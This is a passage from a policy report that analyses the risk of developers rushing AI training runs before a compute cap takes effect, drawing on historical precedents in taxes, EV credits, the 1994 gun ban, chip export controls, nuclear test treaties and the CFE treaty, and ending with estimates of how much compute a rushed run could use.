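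The industry analysts Cox Automotive put electric vehicle sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 234,000, down 46% from the record quarter before it. The approximate totals below are calculated from Cox's percentages, including those in Axios' *The EV hype was real* (2025). Whether the excess before the deadline was larger than the shortfall after it depends on the baseline.

| Quarter of 2025 | Cars sold | Difference from same quarter of 2024 | Difference from April–June 2025 |
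|---|---|---|---|
| July–September | 434,000 | +99,000 | +125,000 |
| October–December | 234,000 | −132,000 | −75,000 |
| Both quarters | 668,000 | −33,000 | +50,000 |

A comparison with 2024 accounts for seasonal patterns, while a comparison with spring 2025 better reflects the market buyers faced that summer. By the end of 2025, it was therefore unclear whether the sales gained before the deadline exceeded those lost in the months after it.

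Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026) counts 262,649 sales in the third quarter of 2026, the most since the record quarter. Every quarter since the credits ended has therefore been at least 46,000 sales below the spring of 2025, so the running total is now negative on either baseline. But many of the missing sales are a lasting response to higher prices, which would have followed even if the credits had ended without warning. The gap left by early purchases should close with time. Sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 6% higher than in the second but still about a fifth below their level two years earlier, which suggests that early purchases explain only part of the fall.

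### Why some deadlines cause bigger surges

People moved the most income when it was easy to move. Executives without share options were only a sixth as responsive to the 1993 tax increase as executives overall. In Britain, HMRC estimated that 85% of the employment income that people took early came from the following year, but only 45% of the dividends did. The rest of the dividends came from later years, probably because a company can hold profits for years and pay them out when its owners choose. Danish employees, who needed their employer's help and had to wait for the money, rarely delayed more than a month or two of pay. About 1.5% of them delayed both November's and December's wages, and only 0.4% delayed October's as well.

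People with more to gain also responded more. Among Danes who stood to gain, the tax saving was about 7% of the pay they moved, so the best paid could save the most money. Close to 8% of the top 1% of earners moved pay, compared with 1 to 2% of those between the 80th and 90th percentiles. Better advice among top earners may explain some of the difference.

The effect of advance notice depends on how long the activity takes. Seven weeks was enough time to postpone a planned delivery but not to conceive and bear a child. Britain's earlier changes to top tax rates generally took effect as soon as governments announced them, so taxpayers had no time to move income. For Larkfield, a training run already planned for just after the cap is like a scheduled delivery, because its date can be moved at short notice. A second model that nobody has yet designed would need much longer notice, so a short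 interval is more likely to change when training happens than to increase the total amount.

The low response in Denmark is a poor guide to how AI developers would behave. A company able to train above the cap would certainly know about the cap, and wouldn't need an employer's permission to train sooner. Averages also matter less when there are few participants. Eisner alone accounted for more than 2% of the 1993 fall in taxable income among the million highest-paid Americans. If the cap were so high that only a few companies could exceed it in time, one company's decision could account for much of the surge.

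### Why retiming matters more for AI models

When people take income early, the government taxes it once at the old rate, and the effect then fades. Britain lost about £1 billion this way, and by the third year after the surge only a small part of the shortfall remained. By contrast, an exempt model can stay in use for as long as the cap lasts. A closer parallel is a wind farm that earns tax credits for years because its builders started work before a deadline.

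Moving Larkfield's run from month 22 to month 18 gives the company a finished model with five times the training compute that the 10²⁶ FLOP cap allows, even though a tax economist would record the move as pure retiming, with no net increase. Even a much smaller move could make a model exempt, since a run due to end two weeks after the cutoff date needs to finish only two weeks sooner. Runs this close to the date are also the least expensive to bring forward. For a cap with grandfathering, the number and abilities of the exempt models therefore matter more than whether total training rises.

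The shortfall after the deadline would also be much less informative for a compute cap than for a tax rise. Britons could still earn more than £150,000 after April 2010, so the income missing from later returns helped HMRC estimate how much people had moved forward. A compute cap, if developers obeyed it, would reduce training above the ceiling to zero whether or not anyone had rushed. Researchers would have to measure the surge only from the excess before the cap, by comparing what developers trained after the announcement with what they had planned before it. Developers with smaller runs would make a poor comparison group, because a rush by the largest companies could raise the price of the chips they all use.

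## Buying and making more before a ban: assault weapons and AI chips

In September 1994 the United States banned new semiautomatic assault weapons for ten years but let people keep and resell those already made. The exemption resembled grandfathering for AI models, and the weapons it covered last for decades. Gun makers and buyers had almost ten months' warning while Congress debated the ban, and researchers tracked prices and production before and after it.

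### What the law banned and what it left legal

A semiautomatic gun fires one shot for each pull of the trigger and then reloads itself. The 1994 law prohibited making, transferring or possessing 18 named semiautomatic models and their variations, along with other semiautomatics that had at least two military-style features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. It also banned most magazines (the containers that feed ammunition into a gun) that held more than ten rounds. The magazine ban affected many more guns, because plenty of ordinary pistols and rifles took large magazines.

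Assault weapons and large magazines made before 13 September 1994 stayed legal to own and sell. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) reports that Americans then owned more than 1.5 million assault weapons, and that industry sources put the supply of large magazines at 25 million in 1995. These figures are rough, partly because Congress had dropped a plan to register later sales of the exempt guns.

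Manufacturers could also keep selling near-copies of banned guns. Colt's legal version of its AR-15 rifle had no flash hider or bayonet mount but was otherwise essentially the same gun. It also accepted the old 30-round magazines.

### How the debate led to a glut

In November 1993, the Senate voted to add the assault weapons ban to a crime bill. Distributors, dealers and collectors expected the guns to become valuable once production stopped, so they bought early and pushed prices up. *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) reports that prices of the banned guns and magazines rose by 50% or more during 1993 and 1994. The AR-15 and its copies at least doubled in price in the year before the ban. Prices for two brands of cheap pistol that the ban did not cover stayed about the same throughout.

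Higher prices gave manufacturers a reason to make more. Output of five groups of assault weapons and their legal versions averaged 91,000 a year from 1989 to 1993, then rose to about 204,000 in 1994. Makers of the two cheap pistol brands cut production by 35% over the same period.

The shortage that buyers expected did not happen. Within months of the ban, prices of AR-15s had fallen to near their 1992 level, and prices of a group of assault pistols, which had risen by 47%, had fallen by about 20%. Roth and Koper attribute the drop to overproduction, which the buyers' own orders had encouraged, and to legal near-copies.

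The production figures are approximate because federal records did not separate rifles by model, and the 1994 total may include some legal versions made after the ban. Total American handgun production was also rising in the early 1990s, which Koper and colleagues link to fear of crime and the debate over background checks for buyers. But it peaked in 1993, a year before assault pistol production did. It also grew more slowly, by 47% between 1990–91 and 1993–94, compared with 69% for assault pistols.

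Some rifles that the law did not cover also rose temporarily in price. Koper and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which rifles Congress would ban. A compute cap could have a similar effect if negotiators had not yet agreed on the limit. With ceilings of 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP both under discussion, a developer might rush a 10²⁶ FLOP training run that the final treaty would have allowed.

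### Why some exempt goods stayed expensive

Large magazines for handguns kept much of their price increase, while assault rifles and rifle magazines did not. The table is calculated from Koper and colleagues' price estimates, which adjust for inflation and for the mix of products on sale. Each column starts at 100 in 1993.

| Year | Assault rifles | Large magazines for handguns | Large magazines for rifles |
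|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 116 | 146 | 173 |
| 1995 | 131 | 227 | 135 |
| 1996 | 104 | 195 | 154 |
| 1997 | 104 | 210 | 127 |
| 1998 | 103 | 179 | 112 |

Assault rifle prices appear to rise less here than in Roth and Koper's earlier study because these figures are annual averages from a national price guide. Roth and Koper tracked distributors' advertisements over shorter periods, which captured brief peaks.

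Buyers who could not get a banned AR-15 could buy a new, legal rifle that did nearly the same job. Production of these near-copies fell by about half after the ban, then recovered, and manufacturers made more in 1999 than in 1994. But there was no new legal substitute for a 15-round magazine, and every new pistol that accepted old magazines added to the demand for them. Rifle magazines were easier to find because army surplus ones fitted several popular models.

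For AI, the value of an exemption similarly depends on how closely a model trained just below the cap can match an exempt one. If customers could barely tell Larkfield's planned model from one that complied with the cap, the exemption would be worth little, however few exempt models existed. If the extra compute gave the model an ability that no compliant model had, Larkfield could charge for it as owners of handgun magazines did.

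The law's expected duration also matters. Three months before the assault weapons ban was due to expire, Koper and colleagues expected exempt guns to lose value if Congress let it lapse, which Congress did. A developer has less to gain from an exempt model if it expects the cap to last two years rather than twenty.

### A surge with no formal notice

President Clinton signed the ban on 13 September 1994, and it took effect the same day. Congress had held its final vote 19 days earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*. Manufacturers responded to the debate rather than waiting for the law to pass, which would have left them less than three weeks. Imports of several assault rifles had likewise jumped before a 1989 federal ban on importing them.

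Governments therefore cannot prevent a rush simply by making a cap binding on the day they sign it. If a legislature debates the cap in public for ten months, anyone affected has ten months' notice. Koper and colleagues expected that even talk of extending the ban to more guns would raise the prices and production of those guns. A treaty between rival powers would be even harder to prepare quietly, since each government would need to consult its own industry and lawmakers.

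AI developers may still respond less than gun makers did to a limit that is only under discussion. In June 1994, a manufacturer could sell a rifle at the inflated price and keep the money whether or not the bill passed, because the buyer took the risk. But Larkfield would own the model it had rushed to train and would bear the loss if the treaty collapsed, unless customers or investors had paid in advance.

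### How long the exempt stock lasted

Koper and colleagues concluded from the steady prices that there were enough exempt assault weapons to meet demand through the late 1990s. Some pistol makers had sold nearly all their new large ammunition magazines by 1995, but in 1997 and 1998 distributors advertised about four times as many large magazines per periodical issue as in the previous five years.

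The US stock of magazines grew after the ban because the exemption also covered old magazines made abroad. Importers brought in nearly 4.8 million between 1994 and 2000, including 3.7 million in 1999, and had permission to import 47 million. They had to certify that the magazines predated the ban, but officials found this hard to check. A national compute cap with a similar exemption could let companies keep bringing in older models from other countries.

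Even without the rush, the exemption would have left well over a million assault weapons in circulation. Manufacturers made about 113,000 extra guns in 1994, roughly 8% of the 1.5 million already in private hands. Nobody published production figures for magazines, but Koper and colleagues think makers probably increased output of those too.

Whether the same would be true of AI depends on the ceiling. MIRI's low ceiling would have exempted dozens of existing models, so a few more rushed to completion would have added little. If the ceiling were higher than any completed run, the only exempt models would be those that developers finished between its announcement and the date it took effect.

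### Did the exempt stock weaken the ban?

Roth and Koper's early results suggested that speculation had temporarily kept the guns away from criminals. Police requests to trace the history of assault weapons fell by 20% from 1994 to 1995, compared with 11% for all guns. The researchers had wondered whether disappointed speculators would sell to criminals and report the guns stolen, but assault weapons fell as a share of reported thefts. Dealers and collectors seemed to hold most of the surplus.

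The later study, by some of the same researchers, was less encouraging. Assault weapons' share of gun crime fell after the ban, by 17% to 72% in the six cities examined, mainly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. But guns with large magazines, which had made up 14% to 26% of crime guns before the ban, remained as common or became more common through at least the late 1990s. Koper and colleagues attributed this to the "immense stock" of exempt magazines and the later imports. They withdrew their earlier guess that use of large magazines had fallen, and said they could not clearly credit the ban with any of the decline in gun violence. They also expected any effect to be small even if Congress renewed the law, because few attacks involve more than ten shots.

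Other researchers and campaigners dispute parts of this account. The Congressional Research Service notes that police trace only some of the guns they recover, and that opponents of the ban put assault weapons at about 2% of violent crimes both before and after it. If the opponents are right, even the modest success with assault pistols is doubtful. In support of restrictions, Klarevas (2023), an expert witness for the defence in a lawsuit over gun restrictions, cites his own 2019 study of shootings that killed at least six people. It found substantially fewer such shootings, and fewer deaths in them, where large magazines were banned.

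Both results could be correct, since massacres make up a tiny share of gun crime and a law might reduce them without changing the total. Klarevas compared places with and without bans, which does not isolate the effect of exempt magazines. Koper and colleagues offer more direct evidence of that effect because they tracked the exempt goods from the market to police records. Their evidence supports the limited conclusion that a ban with a large exempt stock works slowly, and that this one expired before anyone had shown a fall in the criminal use of large magazines.

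The stock of exempt guns and magazines eventually shrinks as they break, get lost or end up in police storerooms. AI models do not wear out, so exempt ones would become less important only if models trained under the cap caught up with them or governments withdrew them. If several developers finished exempt models before the cap and then competed on price, more people would use those models, whereas surplus guns can sit unused in collections.

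### Chips bought before export controls

Buying ahead of a limit has also happened with AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China in several rounds since 2022, and after the first round, Chinese companies had good reason to expect more restrictions.

Buyers had little chance to anticipate that first round of controls, which no legislature had debated. Nvidia told investors that on 26 August 2022 the US government had imposed a licence requirement on its A100 and H100 chips with immediate effect. Nvidia then designed versions with slower connections between chips, the A800 and H800, which it could still sell in China. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. About $1 billion was for delivery in 2023 and the rest for 2024.

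The new controls, announced in October 2023, covered both chips. They were due to take effect after 30 days, but a week after the announcement Nvidia disclosed that officials had applied them to its chips immediately. Unshipped orders now needed a licence, so ordering early did not protect buyers.

In April 2025 the government also restricted Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, by requiring a licence to sell it there. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter before the restriction, and could not ship a further $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and components it no longer had a use for. Nvidia lost money because the limit took effect before it could deliver, whereas the speculators who bought assault weapons in 1994 lost money because the expected shortage did not occur.

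Chinese companies also bought memory and chipmaking machines ahead of export controls. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half of that year. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 49% in the first quarter of 2024.

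These figures do not show how much of the buying was stockpiling. Chinese demand for AI chips was growing quickly anyway, and ASML attributed much of its increase to old orders it could finally fill. Controls can also loosen, and a company that stockpiled H20s might have done better to wait. In January 2026 the US government agreed to consider licences, case by case, for Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip.

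### Storing chips and storing models

A company can escape export controls by buying chips before the rule takes effect, because the controls restrict who can obtain chips. A compute cap restricts how chips are used, so Larkfield could own a million H100s when the cap took effect and still be unable to lawfully train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Stockpiled chips would help Larkfield break the cap only if it could hide them or if monitoring failed.

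A finished exempt model is better to hold than chips, because its owner has already done the training that the cap forbids. It is also far easier to store. A trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive, while the chips that trained it fill a building and draw as much power as a town.

The model still needs chips to run, however, as an old magazine needs a gun. Larkfield would have a reason to keep buying chips after the cap took effect, so that it could serve its exempt model to more customers. A cap on training alone would allow this. Limits on the number of chips, or on how developers use them, could make an exempt model less valuable even though it remained legal.

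## Weapons tests and transfers rushed ahead of arms treaties

Gun makers and chip buyers hurried to beat limits a government was about to impose on them. In arms control, the governments that hurry are also the ones that must agree to the limit, and the same would be true of a compute cap negotiated between the United States and China. Governments have rushed to test nuclear weapons before limits on testing, and the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons before a treaty on conventional (non-nuclear) forces.

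### Ten weeks' notice in 1958

On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for twelve months from 31 October, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop too. The United States would extend the pause year by year if disarmament made progress. Meade recounts in *Hardtack I* that the United States had finished a series of 35 tests four days before the announcement.

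In the ten weeks before the deadline, the United States fired 37 more devices in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II, and three high above the South Atlantic. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) dates each test. Seventeen of the Nevada tests took place in the last nine days, four of them on 30 October.

Some of these tests would have happened anyway. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, McCone (1958) asked Eisenhower in late August to approve nine detonations in Nevada, six of which belonged to a series already planned for that autumn. He also asked for up to seven safety tests, to check that an accident would not set off a significant nuclear reaction. This made at most 16 tests, though McCone warned that he might add other small ones. The final series had 19 weapons tests and 18 safety experiments. Without the deadline, officials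 might have carried out some of the extra tests in 1959 or 1960, so the figures don't show whether the deadline increased the total number of tests or only moved some of them earlier.

The surge gave American weapons designers safety data and results from small devices. The largest Nevada explosion equaled 22,000 tons of TNT, while one in the earlier Pacific series equaled 9.3 million tons. After talks with Eisenhower, McCone's commission dropped a large missile-warhead test that the Department of Defense wanted.

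The other two nuclear powers also kept testing. Britain exploded four devices at Christmas Island between 22 August and 23 September. The Soviet Union, which had announced its own halt in March, resumed on 30 September. It stopped a few days after the American deadline, according to an archived document published by the human-rights group ICAAD.

The rush may have begun before Eisenhower spoke. Meade notes that the president's announcement surprised nobody, because talks were already under way. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before. ICAAD's document describes the Pacific series as intensive and notes that testing there and in Nevada in the same year broke the usual pattern of alternating between the two. But the commission had told Eisenhower in January of its plans for both sites, so the Pacific tests are weaker evidence of a surge than those added in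 August.

The suspension still took effect and lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing with what the Department of Energy calls the largest number of tests ever conducted in a series. The United States followed on 15 September.

### A size limit with 21 months' notice

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is closer to a compute cap because it banned only tests above a certain size. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 3 July 1974. From 31 March 1976, it limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The table shows how many American tests exceeded 200 kilotons, based on the Department of Energy's list.

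| Period | Length | US tests above 200 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| July 1972 to signature | 24 months | 1 |
| Signature to early May 1975 | 10 months | 0 |
| 14 May 1975 to 17 March 1976 | 10 months | 12 |

Half of the twelve tests above the limit took place in the last five weeks. The true number above the limit may be higher, because the list gives the yields of many other tests only as a range of 20 to 200 kilotons.

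The United States carried out 24 tests in 1973 and 22 in 1975, but more of the 1975 tests were large. Developers facing a compute cap could likewise use their chips for one training run above the limit instead of several smaller ones.

No published schedule shows how many of the twelve tests the United States would have carried out without the treaty. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Timerbaev (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation to the negotiations, cites press reports of seven American tests above 150 kilotons from 1969 to 1973, and an official count of 18 Soviet ones. He writes that both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s. That account, together with the single large test in the two years before signature, suggests that the deadline caused most of the surge. However, several large designs may simply have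 been ready for testing in 1975. It is unclear what the United States gained from the twelve tests, because the list gives their purpose only as "weapons related".

Military officials also tried to protect their plans by seeking a higher limit. The Soviet agencies wanted permission for one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. Timerbaev heard from an American official that the US military had wanted a ceiling of 600 kilotons. Henry Kissinger thought that too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, then had President Nixon hold out for 150. AI developers could similarly lobby for a higher compute cap, and a developer that succeeded would not need to rush its training runs.

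The surge did not visibly damage the agreement. Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but in 1976 each announced that it would respect the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. A White House document in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* attributes the delay up to 1976 to the need for a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports that later critics objected on other grounds, arguing that the limit would preserve a Soviet lead in high-yield warheads and that estimates of Soviet yields could be wrong by a factor of two. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 14 years after its limit began to apply.

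### The last French and Chinese tests

By 1995, negotiators in Geneva were working on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to forbid nuclear test explosions of any size. The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing, and France had paused for three years. On 13 June, France's new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight tests in the South Pacific between September and May 1996. His military advisers had strongly recommended them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995). French scientists wanted data for computer simulations that could replace live tests, and Chirac wanted to finish the tests in time to sign the treaty.

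France had been observing a moratorium, so these tests were additions to its existing policy rather than part of a regular programme. The Independent reported that France had realised late that a ban might come and feared falling behind technically.

France carried out six of the eight planned tests, the last on 27 January 1996. Chirac ended the series four months early after protests and boycotts of French goods. Strategic analysts quoted in the Moscow Times article *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* thought the political damage almost certainly outweighed the military gain.

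China had never joined the pause. *China continues bomb tests in Xinjiang* (Cheng, 1995) reports that it tested on 15 May 1995, two days after promising to try hard not to test before a ban was agreed. Cheng reported that China had scheduled five tests for that year, but it carried out only two, as many as in 1994. After another test on 8 June 1996, China announced that it would conduct one more before September "to ensure the safety of its nuclear weapons" and then stop (IAEA, *Communication of 9 June 1996 Received from the Permanent Mission of China*, 1996). The final test followed on 29 July. Two tests a year hardly count as a surge, though China clearly timed the last one to fit the treaty.

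The negotiations survived and may even have benefited. The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last* reports that France promised in Geneva that its tests would be its last and argued that the ban should cover every nuclear explosion, which appeared to help the talks. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1996) expressed regret at China's final test but welcomed its moratorium. France and China signed the treaty when it opened for signature on 24 September 1996. The CTBTO's *Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test* records that France ratified it together with Britain in April 1998 and dismantled its test sites. Neither China nor the United States, which had conducted no final series, had ratified it by 2011.

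### Tanks moved beyond the Urals

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 19 November 1990. It limited how many tanks, artillery pieces and other major weapons each country could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Countries had to destroy or convert any excess. Weapons east of the Urals did not count, so the Soviet Union could avoid destroying a tank by moving it east before the treaty applied.

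The table's figures for Soviet holdings come from a history of the treaty published by FAS. Those for transfers and later destruction come from the Soviet Union's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991).

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held west of the Urals, July 1988 | 41,580 | 57,800 | 42,400 |
| Held west of the Urals, November 1990 | 20,694 | 29,348 | 13,828 |
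| Moved east, January 1989 to November 1990 | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 |
| Later pledged for destruction or conversion in the east | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 |

The Soviet Union would have moved or scrapped many of these weapons even without a treaty. In December 1988, before the talks began, Mikhail Gorbachev promised to cut Soviet forces in the region by 10,000 tanks and 8,500 artillery systems within two years, according to a US Senate committee report reproduced in FAS's *Inspections and Verification*. Soviet troops then had to leave Eastern Europe as its communist governments fell. But Soviet holdings west of the Urals fell by about twice as many tanks and more than three times as much artillery as Gorbachev had promised. The withdrawal also doesn't explain why so much equipment crossed the Urals as well as it explains why the equipment left Eastern Europe.

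The Soviet Union used 8,000 of the tanks to equip units in the east and put the other 8,400 into storage. It would have had to destroy most of the 57,000 weapons it moved if it had left them in Europe, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*. By comparison, the treaty required the whole Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to destroy just over 34,600 weapons. The transfers broke no agreement and took place before the Soviet Union had even the limited duties of a signatory, but NATO considered them contrary to the spirit of the talks.

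The rush also made other governments distrust the Soviet figures. American officials first told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet declaration was short by 20,000 to 40,000 items. By January 1991, US intelligence had cut its estimate to 2,000 or 3,000. Most of the supposed gap was equipment that the Soviet Union had moved, and its foreign minister had listed the transfers in a letter a month before the signing. Inspectors could have similar doubts about AI developers' first declarations under a compute cap if chips and models had changed hands just before the inspections.

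The Soviet military did more harm with a second manoeuvre. It reassigned three army divisions to the navy and gave other equipment to coastal-defence and missile forces, then argued that the treaty did not cover any of this equipment. The Soviet Union repeated this claim in its updated figures in February 1991, and Secretary of State James Baker announced the same day that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. In March, Baker told his Soviet counterpart that 22 countries had signed the treaty and only one had changed the rules.

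The two sides reached a settlement on 14 June 1991. The Soviet Union agreed to count the naval equipment towards its limits, and separately pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. It also promised not to use the equipment it had moved as a strategic reserve. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in July. Russia, which inherited the pledge, missed the deadline and did not finish destroying or converting the tanks until June 2003.

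The pledge covered about a quarter of the weapons moved, so the Soviet Union kept most of what it gained. Moving the weapons contributed to a delay of nearly eight months before the treaty reached the Senate, although the naval dispute caused much of that delay.

### When mutual restraint is stable

The earlier rule for Larkfield compared the value of an exempt model with the cost of finishing it early. Governments make a similar calculation, but the value of a new weapon depends more on what their rival does. A country gains little security from a better warhead if its rival gets one too, and it may feel less safe if only the rival does.

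Suppose two states are negotiating a limit, and each can hold back or rush before it takes effect. A state gains *a* from being ahead of a rival that held back and loses *b* from being behind one that rushed. Rushing itself loses a state *r*, which covers the money spent, the protests and the risk of wrecking the talks. If both rush, neither gets ahead and each loses *r*. The table uses invented values of *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *r* = 3, and lists the first state's result first.

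| | Second state holds back | Second state rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| First state rushes | −1, −6 | −3, −3 |

If the second state holds back, the first should too, because it would lose 3 by rushing and gain a lead worth only 2. If the second state rushes, the first should rush too, since it would lose 3 instead of 6. Mutual restraint and mutual rushing are therefore both stable, because neither state can do better by changing course alone. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but each has to trust the other to hold back.

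The amount of trust they need follows from the same numbers. When *r* lies between *a* and *b*, a state should hold back only if it puts the chance of its rival rushing below

(r − a) ÷ (b − a)

which here is (3 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 25%. If *r* is less than both *a* and *b*, each state does better by rushing whatever the other does, and restraint is unstable even with perfect trust. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is greater than both, neither has a reason to rush.

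The three nuclear powers that tested up to the 1958 deadline may have been in a prisoner's dilemma, or they may have just expected one another to rush. The French tests show that other states can keep holding back when one does not. The Spokesman-Review reported in June 1995 that some American military experts wanted a few more tests before a permanent ban, but the United States, Russia and Britain did not resume testing. France was trying to catch up with them, so its tests did them little harm, which makes *b* small. A rush by China or the United States to train a more capable AI model would worry the other far more.

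Restraint is easier if each side can see the other's preparations and has time to respond, because a state that rushes early then gives its rival a chance to catch up, which lowers *a*. Seismometers can detect large underground tests and satellites can photograph tanks, but from outside, a forbidden training run looks much like any other heavy use of a data centre. Even good monitoring helps less in the last weeks before a deadline, when there is no time to respond. That may be why so many tests in 1958 and 1976 came just before the deadline, although tests also take time to prepare, and any deadline tends to produce late work.

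AI companies also worry about rivals, but a company in second place can still make money, and it can expect its government to punish competitors that break the law. No authority above the United States and China could punish either of them for breaking a treaty. States also negotiate their own exemptions. None of the test limits required a country to give up the data or warheads it had gained from earlier tests, so in the rule for Larkfield the chance of an exemption, *e*, would have been close to 1. A government that feared falling behind could also lower Larkfield's cost by paying for its early run or lending it chips. A treaty could therefore produce a larger surge than a national law with the same cap and notice.

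### Whether a surge can be the price of agreement

A surge of tests might make a treaty possible if a military will accept a ban only after it has the data it wants. The best example is France, where Chirac's advisers wanted the tests and he presented them as a step towards signing. France then supported a complete ban and ratified it early. The 1958 tests support the argument less well. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense chose tests they considered essential before the suspension, but there is no sign that Eisenhower needed their consent to announce it.

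The evidence that France needed its tests is also weaker than it looks. France had already promised to sign a test ban, and Chirac held only six of the eight planned tests. The United States, Russia and Britain signed without a final series. A government that wants to test has every reason to describe testing as a condition of signing, and its negotiating partners cannot easily tell whether it would have signed anyway.

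The Soviet military resisted the 1990 treaty even after moving 57,000 weapons out of the treaty's reach. Its leaders then tried to exempt several thousand more by reassigning them. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, the General Staff strongly opposed counting these weapons and gave way only after Gorbachev ordered its chief not to come home from Washington without a settlement. Concessions may win a military's consent when it has a specific need, such as data for a simulation, but are less likely to work when it objects to the limit itself.

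The bargain would have some appeal for a compute cap. Larkfield might stop lobbying against the cap once it had finished its model, and might even support a rule that kept competitors from building one as capable. But test data helped France maintain weapons it already had, whereas an AI developer's last run would create a new, more capable system of the kind the cap is meant to prevent.

The size of the concession matters too. Before the first explosion, Chirac announced a maximum number of tests and an end date, so other countries knew how much testing they were being asked to tolerate. Governments negotiating a compute cap could similarly agree on a short list of final training runs, each with a maximum size. The list would limit the surge only if they exempted no other runs, because developers left off it would otherwise still have a reason to hurry.

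## How much AI training could be brought forward

Governments need to know how large a surge in training before the cap could be, whether they try to prevent it or agree to tolerate part of it. Its size depends on how many chips developers have, what else they use them for, and how much they would gain by training later with better methods.

### From chips and days to FLOP

The formula for training compute given earlier shows how large a rushed run could be. If 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second (about that of an H100), achieve 40% of that speed for 90 days, the run uses

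100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The table repeats the sum for other intervals and for a larger cluster, assuming that training fills all the time available.

| Interval | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 180 days | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 365 days | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

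Both columns describe clusters similar to real ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using a single Amazon campus in Indiana with the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If Anthropic had used the whole campus to train one model, it could have passed 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest ceiling in the published plans, in 58 days.

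The 40% is optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s, the version of the H100 with slower connections. At 15%, the 90-day run on 100,000 chips comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above a cap of 10²⁶. A developer short of time could make up some of the difference by switching from 16-bit to less precise 8-bit numbers, which raises a chip's peak speed by about half in Denain and Wu's figures.

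### Why a surge might be small

Developers already have strong reasons to train quickly, and they have few idle chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry could not get enough compute to meet demand, even with record spending. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026.

If the cap took effect soon after it was announced, newly ordered chips would arrive too late to use. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery, although by the end of that year it needed only weeks. Large sites take longer. The capacity Anthropic ordered from Amazon and Google in April 2026 will come into use over several years. Buying chips early, as Chinese companies did before export controls, would therefore help only a developer that had long notice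 of the cap.

Chips already on order would still arrive during the interval. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a developer would have about 40% more computing power after 90 days and four times as much after a year. The developer would have received these chips without a cap, so they are not part of the surge, but they allow larger training runs late in a long interval.

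Preparation is harder to speed up. Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates data and checks that its methods still work as the model grows. A company that learned of a cap this week and started training next week would have to rely on methods it had already tested. If the run failed, the company might not have time for another before the cap took effect.

### Chips taken from experiments and customers

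A developer with no idle chips can still move chips from other work to training. The table shows how four companies divided their spending on compute. R&D (research and development) includes experiments, data generation and final training runs. Nearly all the rest pays for running finished models for customers.

| Company | Period | R&D's share of compute spending | Final runs' share of R&D compute spending |
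|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | Unknown |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | 79% | 22.6% |
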